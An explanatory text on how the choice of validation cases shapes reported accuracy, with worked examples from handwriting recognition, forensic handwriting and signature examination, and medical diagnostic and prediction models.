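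Testing programs on the same digits makes their ranking more reliable than the uncertainty in their separate error rates suggests. Suppose one program misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and another misreads 170. Although the 95% intervals for the two error rates overlap, both programs read the same digits, so the comparison depends only on the digits that exactly one of them misreads. If the weaker program alone misreads 40 and the stronger alone misreads 10, a split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance. Testers choosing between two systems should therefore run both on the same pages.

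### From single digits to whole numbers

People usually need to read handwritten numbers with several digits. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, used the writers' identities that Yadav and Bottou had recovered to assemble 10,000 American ZIP codes, each from five digits by one person. The best program misread 0.83% of single MNIST digits but 2.99% of the codes, because one wrong digit makes the whole code wrong and can send a letter to the wrong town.

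If every digit had the same independent chance of an error, the rate for a five-digit code would be

$$1-(1-0.0083)^5 \approx 4.1\%.$$

The true figure was lower, probably in part because ZIP codes contain a different mix of digits from MNIST, with few eights and nines. It may also have been lower because an untidy writer can cause two errors in one code, which then count as a single failure.

About half of the misread codes were numbers that no place in America uses, so a sorting machine could detect them and pass the envelope to a clerk. The other half were valid codes for other places. A post office would want to know both error rates, and testing on single digits can't measure either.

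Wagstaff also compared error rates by region, since codes from one region share their opening digits. The program with the best national average was five points worse than an older type of program on codes from part of the West, while the older program was 11 points worse in Puerto Rico. Regions had about 100 codes each on average, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. But they show how a program that has trouble with one digit can repeatedly misread codes for the same towns.

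A test on separate digits can also be unfairly hard. Wagstaff shows a shape that could be a five or a nine. The writer's other digits include a clear nine that looks quite different, so the unclear one is probably a five. A person reading the envelope would use that clue, and a program that reads the whole number could use it too.

### Character and word error rates

For longer texts, testers count how many changes it would take to turn the system's transcription into the correct one. If $S$ is the number of characters to replace, $D$ the number the system left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number of characters in the correct text, the character error rate is

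$$\text{CER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

The word error rate is the same calculation with words in place of characters. Here is a line from an imaginary account book, with a system's attempt at it:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct | Paid the smith 14 shillings for nails |
| System | Paid the smiths 11 shilings for nails |

The system added an "s", replaced a "4" with a "1" and left out an "l". The correct line has 37 characters, including spaces, so the character error rate is 3/37, or 8.1%. Three of the seven words are wrong, so the word error rate is 42.9%. A seller could therefore quote "92% accuracy" for a line in which nearly half the words are wrong.

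Neither rate reflects how much a mistake matters. Someone searching for payments to smiths would still find this entry, but a historian of prices would record the wrong sum. If the archive mainly wants names, dates and amounts, the tester should score those separately.

The tester also has to decide whether differences in capitals, punctuation and old spellings count as errors, and how to average the error rate. If a system gets a four-character line completely wrong and a 96-character line completely right, it has misread 4% of the characters, but the average of the two lines' error rates is 50%. Either figure can be useful, but two systems' scores are comparable only if the tester calculated them the same way.

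### Writers who appear in both training and test

Suppose an archive holds 400 volumes of court records by 60 clerks. A developer has transcriptions of pages by 20 of them, shuffles those pages, trains a program on most of them and tests it on the rest. The program has then already been trained on the handwriting of every clerk in the test. It may have learned that one clerk's "e" looks like an "o", which doesn't help it read the other 40 clerks.

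With invented figures, say the program has a character error rate of 3% on clerks it has trained on and 9% on new ones. The shuffled test gives 3%. If new clerks wrote 60% of the text in the archive, the error rate there would be

$$0.4 \times 3\% + 0.6 \times 9\% = 6.6\%.$$

To detect this, the developer has to set aside all the pages written by certain clerks, instead of choosing pages individually. MNIST does this with its student writers, and Huang and colleagues took the same precaution with faces. Pages from one volume can cause a similar problem because they often share ink, paper and names.

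Sometimes the same writer should appear in both the training and test data. If an archive wants to transcribe the first half of one clerk's register by hand and have a program finish it, the test should use that clerk's later pages. An error rate measured on other people's handwriting would make the program look worse than it would be at this job.

The number of writers usually matters more than the number of lines. Suppose the archivist checks 500 lines, and the results for two lines in the same hand have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for repeated images of one person, 100 lines from each of five clerks provide as much information as about 24 independent lines, while ten lines from each of 50 clerks provide as much as about 179.

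### Pages that somebody has already cut up

A system that reads forms has to recognise characters, but it also has to find the right box, separate the writing from the printed lines and decide where one character ends and the next begins. Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately excluded these other tasks from their test by giving every participant images of single characters, and they warned that the results could not be used to judge systems that process whole forms.

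A validation set of already separated characters can miss most of a system's mistakes, because it doesn't test the step that separates them. In *Evaluating Form Designs For Optical Character Recognition*, Garris and Dimmick tested a complete system on redesigned American tax forms, and one version of it got 10% of the characters wrong. The major source of errors was the step that cuts writing into characters, mainly because of things the writers did on the form.

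The same happens when a test of old manuscripts supplies one neatly cropped line at a time. For example, a program might misread 4% of the characters on such lines. On full pages it also has to find the lines, and if it overlooks one in 20, all the characters in that line count as missing. The error rate for the page is then

$$5\% + 0.95 \times 4\% = 8.8\%,$$

more than twice as high, even though the program reads exactly as well as before. The estimate assumes that it puts the lines it does find in the right order, which may not be true of a page with notes in the margin. If a person will mark the lines in actual use, the 4% is a fair figure, but the archive then has to pay for that person's time.

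### Leaving out what nobody can read

People who prepare a validation set often leave out words they can't read, because they can't score the system's answer without knowing the correct one. This makes the set easier, since a program probably can't read those words either.

According to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people can recognise essentially all of the digits in MNIST, but they can't recognise a noticeable share of those in an older collection from the American postal service. Programs also make more mistakes on the postal digits.

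Some illegible digits may have been lost before anyone assembled MNIST. NIST's form asked each writer for 130 digits, but Wagstaff found that the published collection has only about 113 per writer. She suggests that the others may be missing because people left boxes blank or wrote illegibly. In the worst case, all 17 missing digits were illegible and a program would misread every one. A program with a 1% error rate on the other 113 would then have an error rate of about 14% on all 130. The true effect is surely much smaller, but nobody can calculate it without knowing why each digit is missing.

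It is better to keep the illegible words in the set and label them. If a sample has 1,000 words, of which 50 are illegible, and the system gets 931 of the other 950 right, its accuracy on legible words is 98%. Its accuracy on all the words is between 93.1% and 98.1%, depending on how many of the 50 it got right. The tester can report both figures, along with how often the system marked an illegible word as uncertain and how often it made up a reading. An invented name in the transcript of a parish register could be worse than a gap, because a reader has no reason to doubt it.

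Legibility also depends on who is reading. A volunteer may give up on a word that a specialist in the period reads easily, and two specialists may read the same word differently. If volunteers choose the words for the test, it will contain only words that volunteers can read.

### Models that may have seen the answers

General-purpose AI models that accept images as well as text can transcribe an old letter without any training on the archive it came from. The tester still has to worry about overlap, because developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include published transcriptions of the test documents. Famous people's letters are especially risky because editors have often published them several times.

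A model trained on the text of a letter could fill in a word it can't read on the page. The test would then measure the model's memory as well as its reading, and an archive that used the model on letters by unknown farmers would get less accurate transcriptions than the tester did. Keeping the images secret wouldn't prevent this if the text is already public.

One check is to compare the model's errors on published and unpublished letters by the same writer, from the same years and in similar condition. If it makes far fewer on the published letters, their text was probably in its training data. The tester can also look for places where a printed edition is wrong. Suppose the manuscript clearly has "Marten" and the editor printed "Martin". A model may output "Martin" just because that name is more common, but if it repeats dozens of the editor's stranger mistakes, the edition was almost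 certainly in its training data.

Unpublished pages are the safest choice for the final score. Once the tester puts them online with their transcriptions, they too may end up in training data, so part of any collection meant for repeated use should stay private.

### Pairs of pages by the same or different writers

Each case in an authorship test pairs questioned writing, whose author is in dispute, with known writing by a particular person. The examiner or program has to determine whether the same person wrote both.

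If 100 people each write five pages, the tester can form 1,000 same-writer pairs of pages and 123,750 different-writer pairs. Most of the different-writer pairs are easy to tell apart, because two people chosen at random often write very differently. A program could get nearly all of them right and still fail on people who learned to write at the same school, so the tester has to decide how many writers with similar handwriting to include.

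Same-writer pairs need just as much care. Nobody writes a word exactly the same way twice, and handwriting also changes with the pen, the surface, illness and mood. Two pages from one sitting may resemble each other much more than a will and a letter written three years earlier. They may also share a pen and a scanner, so a program could match those instead of the handwriting. *A database of handwriting samples for applications in forensic statistics* (Crawford, Ray and Carriquiry, 2019) describes a collection that covers some of this variation. Ninety adults came to three sessions at least three weeks apart and copied three texts three times at each, which produced 2,430 samples.

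These people were writing normally. A person who sends a threatening letter may disguise his handwriting, which makes it look different from his other pages, and a forger tries to make his writing look like somebody else's. A validation set with neither disguised nor forged writing may therefore underestimate both missed matches and false matches.

Past casework can't supply a random sample of forgeries. The most successful ones never become cases, because nobody suspects them. Forgeries that reach an examiner do so because something looked wrong or someone had a reason to challenge the document. Even then, the true author may remain unknown unless the forger confesses. If the court relied mainly on an examiner's opinion, that opinion can't serve as the correct answer in a test of examiners.

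Testers therefore ask volunteers to disguise their writing or copy somebody else's. They then know who wrote each sample, but not whether a student with half an hour to practise writes like a criminal who has spent months preparing a property fraud.

### A large test of forensic examiners

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest study up to that time of how accurately professional examiners judge authorship. Eighty-six practising examiners gave 7,196 responses. Each was assigned 100 comparisons over about ten months, 44 with the same writer and 56 with different writers, but was not told the proportions. The questioned writing was usually about half a page long, and examiners compared it with one to five pages of known writing.

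The study used 180 different comparisons, with writing by 230 people chosen from a pool of more than 4,500. For the different-writer pairs, the researchers looked for people whose writing would look similar to a layperson. They used an automated comparison program and lay judges to find candidates, and then examiners on the research team removed the easy ones. They also cropped some pages to hide obvious differences.

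The examiners answered on a five-point scale. These are the results, without the second answers that the researchers collected by giving people some of the comparisons again:

| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by this person | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written by this person | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written by this person | 2.1% | 47.8% |
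| Not written by this person | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The study's false positive rate was 3.1% and its false negative rate was 1.1%. Examiners were much more willing to say that someone had written a page than to rule someone out, perhaps because a few known pages may not show all the variation in a person's writing.

The researchers also included ten pairs of twins, for which the false positive rate was 8.7%, against 2.5% for other different-writer pairs. One pair accounted for 13 of the 32 false positives for twins. Without that pair the rate for twins would have been about 6%, so the figure depends a lot on which ten pairs were in the study. Most of the examiners who wrongly matched that pair had rated the comparison easy or very easy.

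Eight examiners made more than half of the false positives, and the worst had a false positive rate of 24%. Examiners who had less than two years of formal training, were self-taught, or had testified before finishing their training gave definite answers more often, so they were both right and wrong more often. Hicklin and colleagues therefore warn against applying the average error rate to any particular examiner or document.

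The choice of cases also determines what the 3.1% can be used for. If the researchers had paired people at random, the rate would probably have been lower. If they had included skilled forgeries, it might have been higher, but they left out signatures and asked nobody to distort their writing. Four in five participants said the comparisons were about as hard as their normal work, but this is fairly weak evidence that the mix was realistic, since examiners often rated a comparison as easy and got it wrong.

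The chance that a definite match is correct depends on the case mix as well. In the study, 93.1% of "written by this person" answers were right, with 44% of the comparisons coming from the same writer. If only one in ten did, and examiners behaved as they did in the study, the figure would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.540}{0.1 \times 0.540 + 0.9 \times 0.031} \approx 66\%.$$

If eight in ten came from the same writer, it would be almost 99%. Nobody knows the true proportion in casework, and it probably differs between fraud investigations and family court cases.

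The examiners worked alone, but most laboratories have a second person check the result. When one examiner wrongly declared a match, another examiner who saw the same pages made the same error only 7.9% of the time. A second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion would therefore catch most false matches, so a laboratory that works this way should have a lower error rate than its individual examiners.

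### How to count inconclusive answers

In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), Kukucka argues that the study's false positive rate is too low. The researchers divided 114 false matches by all 3,713 responses to different-writer pairs, including those where the examiner reached no conclusion. He would leave those out, which makes the rate 114 out of 3,166, or 3.6%. He also objects that the researchers counted only definite wrong answers as errors. If wrong answers of "probably written by this person" count too, the rate is 7.9% of all responses, or about 9% of those with a conclusion.

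In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answer that they didn't count inconclusive responses as correct either, and that the 3.6% is one of several rates they had already reported. They add that examiners use "probably" to tell people the evidence is weaker, so it would be wrong to treat such an answer like a definite one.

Both rates are correct, as with images that a camera rejects. An innocent suspect whose writing is about to go to an examiner has a 3.1% chance of a definite false match, and the chance is 3.6% once the examiner has reached some conclusion. Kukucka's objection about "probably" matters more, because a detective or a juror may not hear much difference between "probably wrote it" and "wrote it". Publishing the whole table is safest, since readers can then work out whichever rate they need.

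An examiner who never reaches a conclusion never makes an error. Two participants in the study gave no conclusion in more than half of their comparisons. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* discusses a less extreme example, in which Bird and colleagues asked people to distinguish genuine handwriting from disguised handwriting:

| | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Correct when they gave an answer |
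|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional examiners | 73% | 23% | 4% | 95% |
| Novices | 80% | 8% | 12% | 87% |

The novices were right more often, but the examiners made a third as many mistakes. Bird and colleagues concluded that expertise includes knowing when there is too little evidence to decide. According to the guide, though, telling novices to answer only when they are extremely confident might also reduce their errors. To find out whether examiners see more in the writing, a tester could require both groups to answer every comparison and rate their confidence. The tester could then compare the groups' accuracy on the same share of cases, such as the 77% in which each group was most confident.

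### Programs that identify writers

Programs that compare handwriting usually produce similarity scores, so the threshold and the number of candidates matter as they do in facial recognition. If the false match rate is 1% and the comparisons are independent, a search through 500 people for the author of an anonymous letter will almost always produce at least one false match.

If the writer may not be on the candidate list, the test has to include questioned pages by people outside the list. A historian who knows that one of six clerks wrote a page does not need such pages in the test.

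Using a program to select test pairs can also bias the test against that program. Hicklin and colleagues used FLASH ID, an automated system, to find different writers whose pages it scored as similar, which was a sensible way to find hard cases for human examiners. But comparing FLASH ID with another program on the same pairs would be unfair, because the set would contain many pairs on which FLASH ID was already known to do badly. The other program might do just as badly on its own worst pairs. A fairer comparison would take difficult pairs from both programs, or have people choose them.

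### Random and skilled forgeries of signatures

Signatures are shorter than most questioned documents, and forgers have more reason to practise them. Researchers who test signature verification distinguish two kinds of false signature. A random forgery is another person's genuine signature, which the tester submits as the customer's. A skilled forgery is a copy by someone who has seen the customer's signature and practised it.

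Random forgeries require no further collection once the tester has genuine signatures, since each customer's signature can serve as a forgery of every other customer's. They are also much easier to detect than skilled forgeries, because most of them don't spell the right name. Skilled forgeries require people to copy signatures, so there are usually fewer of them.

The proportion can change a result completely. Imagine a program that, at its chosen threshold, accepts 0.5% of random forgeries and 20% of skilled ones:

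| False signatures in the validation set | Share the program accepts |
|---|---|
| All random | 0.5% |
| 90% random, 10% skilled | 2.45% |
| Half random, half skilled | 10.25% |
| All skilled | 20% |

A seller could truthfully quote any of these as the program's false acceptance rate. The rate for random forgeries might be relevant to a bank that worries about clerks filing forms under the wrong customer. The bank needs the rate for skilled forgeries if it worries about relatives imitating a signature they have seen for years. The tester should report each rate separately, along with the share of genuine signatures the program rejects at the same threshold.

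"Skilled" can also mean very different things. One forger may get a single look at a photocopy, while another has an hour, twenty examples and a video that shows the order of the strokes. If customers sign on a tablet that records speed and pressure, a forgery that looks perfect may still be written too slowly to pass. A useful report includes what the forgers saw, how long they practised and whether they earned more for success.

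When a customer opens an account, the bank has a few of her genuine signatures but no forgeries of them. If a developer trains a signature-checking program on forgeries of her signature and then tests it on more forgeries by the same people, the program has learned from examples that the bank won't have. The test should use customers and forgers who don't appear in the training data, with only as many genuine reference signatures per customer as the bank will have.

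## Medical diagnosis: choosing patients and hospitals

To test a diagnostic system, a hospital needs patients with and without the disease, and must decide which clinics to draw them from. The choice of sick patients affects sensitivity, the share of sick people the system flags, while the choice of healthy patients affects specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The proportion of sick patients affects how often a positive result is right.

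### Sick patients and healthy controls

Suppose a test finds 95% of advanced cancers but only 60% of early ones. If 80% of the cancer patients in the validation set have advanced disease, the sensitivity is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%.$$

If only 20% have advanced disease, it is 67%. Both figures are correct for their own mix of patients, but a screening programme is meant to find cancers early, so its figure should be closer to 67%. A tester who recruits patients on a cancer ward will probably get the higher figure, because more patients there have advanced disease.

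A test's specificity depends on which people without the disease are in the validation set. For example, a blood test might measure a protein that tumours release but that inflammation also raises. It might clear 98% of healthy volunteers but only 80% of people with stomach pain and no cancer. Doctors would use the test on people with stomach pain, so validating it on volunteers would make false alarms look ten times rarer than they are in the clinic.

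*Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) discusses why so many tests looked promising at first but later proved worthless. One reason was that researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, a problem now known as spectrum bias.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how this effect arises. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for example, might be defined as a fasting blood glucose of at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. Every measurement has some error, so a test can easily misclassify somebody whose true level is 7.1 but will rarely miss somebody at 12. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% in the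 population where many people were close to the threshold, compared with 98% and 99% in the one where the sick and the healthy were far apart. Researchers can create that kind of gap by taking their sick patients from a hospital and their controls from the general public.

To measure how much such choices inflate accuracy, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, compared 184 studies of 218 tests. A common measure for such comparisons is the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

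$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}} \times \frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}.$$

Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group had odds ratios about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinic patients. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that ratio would make the test appear to have about 87% for both.

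Other researchers later did a similar analysis of 487 further studies and found that using severe cases and healthy controls raised the odds ratio by a factor of 4.9. Only five of the studies had this design, so the 95% interval was wide, from 0.6 to 37. The effect was far larger for a test for bacterial infection than for a questionnaire about alcohol.

The size of the effect depends on what the test detects. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reviews a blood marker for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the marker scored 0.90 when the controls included healthy people and 0.85 when all the controls had inflammation without infection. The review did not test whether this difference was due to chance. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies with separate control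 groups made little difference to the accuracy of a genetic test for tuberculosis. This may be because the test looks for DNA from the bacterium, which few people without tuberculosis carry, even if they have another illness.

The safest approach is to enrol everyone a doctor would send for the test, in the order they arrive. This can take a long time if the disease is rare. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) quotes a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller of two groups, those with the disease and those without it. If one patient in 100 has the disease, the study has to enrol 10,000 to 20,000 people.

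A cheaper approach is to recruit people with and without the disease separately, but choose those with it from every stage and those without it from patients with similar symptoms at the same clinics. Such a study can estimate sensitivity and specificity. But UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that the study can't estimate how likely a patient is to have the disease, either before the test or after a positive result. The tester has to find out how common the disease is from another source.

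### How often a positive result is right

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Here are its results for 10,000 people in a specialist clinic, where half have the disease, and 10,000 in a screening programme, where 1% do:

| | Specialist clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | 8.3% |
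| Share of all results that are right | 90% | 90% |

The seller could truthfully claim "90% accuracy" in both places, but in the screening programme more than nine positive results in ten are false alarms. With $p$ for the share of people who have the disease (the prevalence), the chance that a positive result is right is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}.$$

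Doctors call the share of positive results that are correct the positive predictive value. A low value can still be acceptable. A positive result from the screening test raises a person's chance of having the disease from 1% to 8%, which may justify a harmless second test but not an operation. A negative result is right 99.9% of the time.

The formula corrects for a difference in prevalence, but not for sensitivity and specificity measured in the wrong patients. In an invented example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have such an infection. A first report compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic and finds 97% for both sensitivity and specificity, which gives a positive predictive value of 78% for the doctor's patients.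 A second report tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers the value to 50%. A doctor who relied on the first report would prescribe far more unnecessary antibiotics than expected.

### Several images of one patient

Patients often have more than one scan, and the developer has to keep all of each patient's images in the same set, either training or validation. Van Calster and colleagues describe a program trained to detect hip fractures from 17,587 X-rays of 6,768 patients. If a patient had images in both sets, the program could recognise a metal screw or an unusually shaped pelvis and repeat the diagnosis that went with it, much as a handwriting program does better on pages by a clerk whose writing it was trained on.

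Shuffling the images makes this overlap almost inevitable. Suppose the developers set aside a random third of the images for validation. For each validation image from a patient with three X-rays, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the patient's other two images was in the training set. The hip researchers' validation set had 5,970 images of 2,256 patients, exactly a third of all the patients, which suggests that they split the collection by patient.

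The same rule applies to slices of one scan, photographs of a person's two eyes and images from repeat visits. A patient may have records at two hospitals under different numbers, so even a validation set from another hospital can contain people from the training set. The developer should compare names and dates of birth across the two sets before removing those details from the records.

The exception is a hospital that wants to monitor patients whose earlier scans helped train the system, which is similar to the case of a clerk whose register is half transcribed.

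### Later patients, other hospitals and other countries

Researchers usually choose among four sources of validation cases:

| Source of the cases | What the result can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one hospital's records | Whether the model fitted chance patterns in its training data | Performance in later years or anywhere else |
| Later patients at the same hospital (temporal validation) | The effect of changes in patients, treatment and equipment | Performance at other hospitals |
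| Other hospitals in the same country (geographic validation) | The effect of different scanners, staff and referral habits | Performance in other health systems |
| Hospitals in other countries (also geographic) | The effect of different populations, health systems and definitions of disease | Whether the model still works where it was built |

For the first kind of test, Collins and colleagues recommend bootstrapping instead of a random split, unless the model takes too long to rebuild many times. The developer builds the model on all the patients, without setting any aside for testing, then draws a new sample of the same size from them, allowing repeats. A second model built on that sample will usually score better on the sample than on the full data, and the difference measures how much overfitting inflates the score. The developer repeats this about 500 times and subtracts the average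 difference from the original model's score. If the original score was 0.85 and the average difference was 0.04, the corrected score is 0.81.

Splitting existing records by date causes a different problem. If the developer tests on the newest patients, they have to train the model on older ones, who may have been treated differently. Testing on the oldest patients shows how well the model would have worked in the past. Collins and colleagues therefore advise developers to build the model on all the records and do the temporal validation on patients who arrive after it is finished.

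Developers with data from many hospitals or regions can test a model on each one in turn, each time building it on all the others. Researchers did this with data from 74,944 British covid patients in nine regions, for a model that predicts which patients will get worse. Its score was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. A single split would have given only one of these scores, without showing how much they vary.

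Hospitals in one country can differ as much as hospitals in different countries. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that tested models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. At cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other hospitals. All the models separated malignant from benign tumours better at the cancer centres. Even among cancer centres in Italy, patients' ages and tumour sizes differed.

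A more distant test isn't always more useful. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend targeted validation, as Sperrin and colleagues do. They give the example of UK Biobank, a popular research collection that enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so a good result there would leave doubt about patients aged 30 or 80. They also ask researchers to state whether they want to confirm a result in similar patients or find out whether the model works in different ones. A good score at a similar hospital nearby is evidence that the result holds for similar patients, but little evidence that the model works for different ones.

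### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Many diagnostic models give each patient a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a model has to give sick patients higher probabilities than healthy ones (discrimination), and its probabilities have to match how often the disease occurs (calibration). If a model is well calibrated, about 20 out of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% have the disease.

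Researchers usually measure discrimination with the c statistic, which runs from 0.5 to 1. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of disease to a random patient who has it than to a random patient who doesn't.

Suppose a model works well at a hospital where 20% of the men referred for tests have prostate cancer. At a second hospital only 10% do, but the model hasn't been adjusted for this and estimates every man's risk at twice its true value. Doubling the estimates doesn't change the order of the patients, so it doesn't change the c statistic. But if doctors recommend a biopsy at an estimated risk of 10%, they will now recommend one to every man whose true risk is above 5%. A report that gave only the c statistic would not show that the estimates were too high.

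The same happens to real models over time. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report how it did on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its c statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. Surgery and anaesthesia had become safer, so the model overestimated the risk while still ranking patients about as well as before.

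Diagnostic models can also lose calibration when they are used in another place. One model for melanoma of the eye, described in *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, had a c statistic of 0.849 in its own data and 0.861 in 240 patients from elsewhere, but its predicted probabilities matched the new patients' outcomes less well.

The simplest check on calibration is to divide the number of patients who had the disease by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 is ideal, but the model can still be wrong about individuals if its errors cancel out. Researchers therefore also calculate the calibration slope, the number $b$ in

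$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated risk and $p$ the true one. A perfectly calibrated model has $a=0$ and $b=1$. If $a$ is 0 but $b$ is only 0.5, patients with an estimated risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those with an estimate of 10% have a true risk of 25%. The estimates are too extreme in both directions.

Riley and colleagues show why one number isn't enough to judge a model's risk estimates. They built a model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack and tested it on 38,642 other patients from the same trial. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths was almost perfect at 1.01, but the calibration slope, which should also be close to 1, was 0.72 because the model overestimated the risk for patients in the most danger. Dividing the patients into ten equal groups would have hidden most of this overestimation, since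 nine of the groups had estimated risks below 20%. Riley and colleagues recommend drawing a continuous curve of actual against estimated risk.

Whether bad calibration matters depends on where doctors make their decision. If they treat patients above a risk of 10%, it makes no difference whether a patient's true risk is 50% or 70%. To measure this, Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the net benefit. With $t$ for the risk at which doctors act, and $TP$ and $FP$ for the numbers of sick and healthy patients above it among $n$ patients,

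$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Acting at 10% means accepting nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so the net benefit is the number of cancers found minus a ninth of the number of unnecessary biopsies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have cancer, and a well-calibrated model flags 80 of them and 225 men without cancer for a biopsy. The net benefit is 80 minus 225/9, or 55 cancers per 1,000 men. If the model overestimates everyone's risk, it might flag 90 men with cancer and 540 without, for a net benefit of 30. This is still better than giving all 1,000 men a biopsy, which has a net benefit of zero.

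A c statistic can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the model. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart disease, whose median c statistic was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in data from clinical trials. Trials often admit only patients who resemble one another, which makes them harder to rank. Correcting for this raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the drop was due to the choice of patients.

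### How much accuracy falls at other hospitals

Most developers of diagnostic AI never test it on patients from elsewhere. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in 40 of 213 studies (18.8%). Most of those 40 used another public collection of scans, such as a later edition of the training collection. Different editions can include the same patients, so such a test may not be external. Tests at several independent hospitals were rare. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found that only two of 61 studies tested the system on data from another institution or region.

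Three other recent reviews compare results from internal and external validation. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* covers programs that look for early stomach cancer in camera images. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* covers lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning for Detecting Referable Age-Related Macular Degeneration on Fundus Photographs* covers an eye disease that can cause blindness.

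| Disease | Sensitivity, internal | Sensitivity, external | Specificity, internal | Specificity, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stomach cancer | 91% | 82% | 93% | 83% |
| Lupus | 92% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Macular degeneration | 90% | 91% | 91% | 94% |

The stomach cancer programs missed twice as many cancers in external data, but only four studies supplied those figures. The lupus average fell by just two points, but the review estimated that sensitivity in a new external study would probably be between 32% and 99%, so a hospital considering buying such a system learns very little from the average.

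These comparisons also mix different programs, because the studies with external validation aren't always the ones with internal results. Following the same program from one dataset to another is more informative. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, did this for 86 programs that read medical images. Of these, 70 did worse on the external data, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* reports that performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 in almost a quarter of the studies.

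The programs listed in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a recent review, show the same variety. One that read brain scans went from 96.4% accuracy to 98.2% at a hospital in India. One that analysed voices fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on the c statistic. Another used handwriting and other movements. It averaged about 82% accuracy across patients with and without the disease, but only 38% to 65% when researchers tested it on a language it hadn't trained on, where a coin toss would average 50%.

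Published results may be too favourable. Collins and colleagues suspect that researchers publish external validations mainly when the model performs well, particularly if they built it themselves. The stomach cancer review found statistical signs of selective publication among its external studies, but the evidence is weak because the test used only four studies.

### Whether a model can ever be "validated"

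Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated. They give three reasons:

1. Patients vary from place to place.
2. So do measurements, both of the disease and of the facts a model uses to predict it.
3. Patients and measurements change over time.

They conclude that a model's performance will vary too, so a good result in one place can't establish that it will work in another.

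The ovarian cancer centres and EuroSCORE support the first and third premises. For the second, Van Calster and colleagues cite the records of 2,407 women examined by 40 clinicians. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% across clinicians. A later survey found that some clinicians asked about it more thoroughly than others, and that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model trained on crude measurements can perform worse when it is given better ones.

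These premises are reasons to expect performance to vary, but they don't establish by how much. The British covid model's performance barely changed between regions. The performance of another covid model, which predicted deaths, varied greatly across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. At a new hospital, its c statistic could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the number of deaths could be from a quarter to almost twice what it predicted. Only tests in many places can show whether a model's performance varies this much.

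If "validated" means proven to work everywhere and forever, no number of tests could validate a model, whether they cover one hospital or fifty. But Van Calster and colleagues say that good, consistent results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, though still no guarantee. They object to treating one favourable external validation as enough to certify a model.

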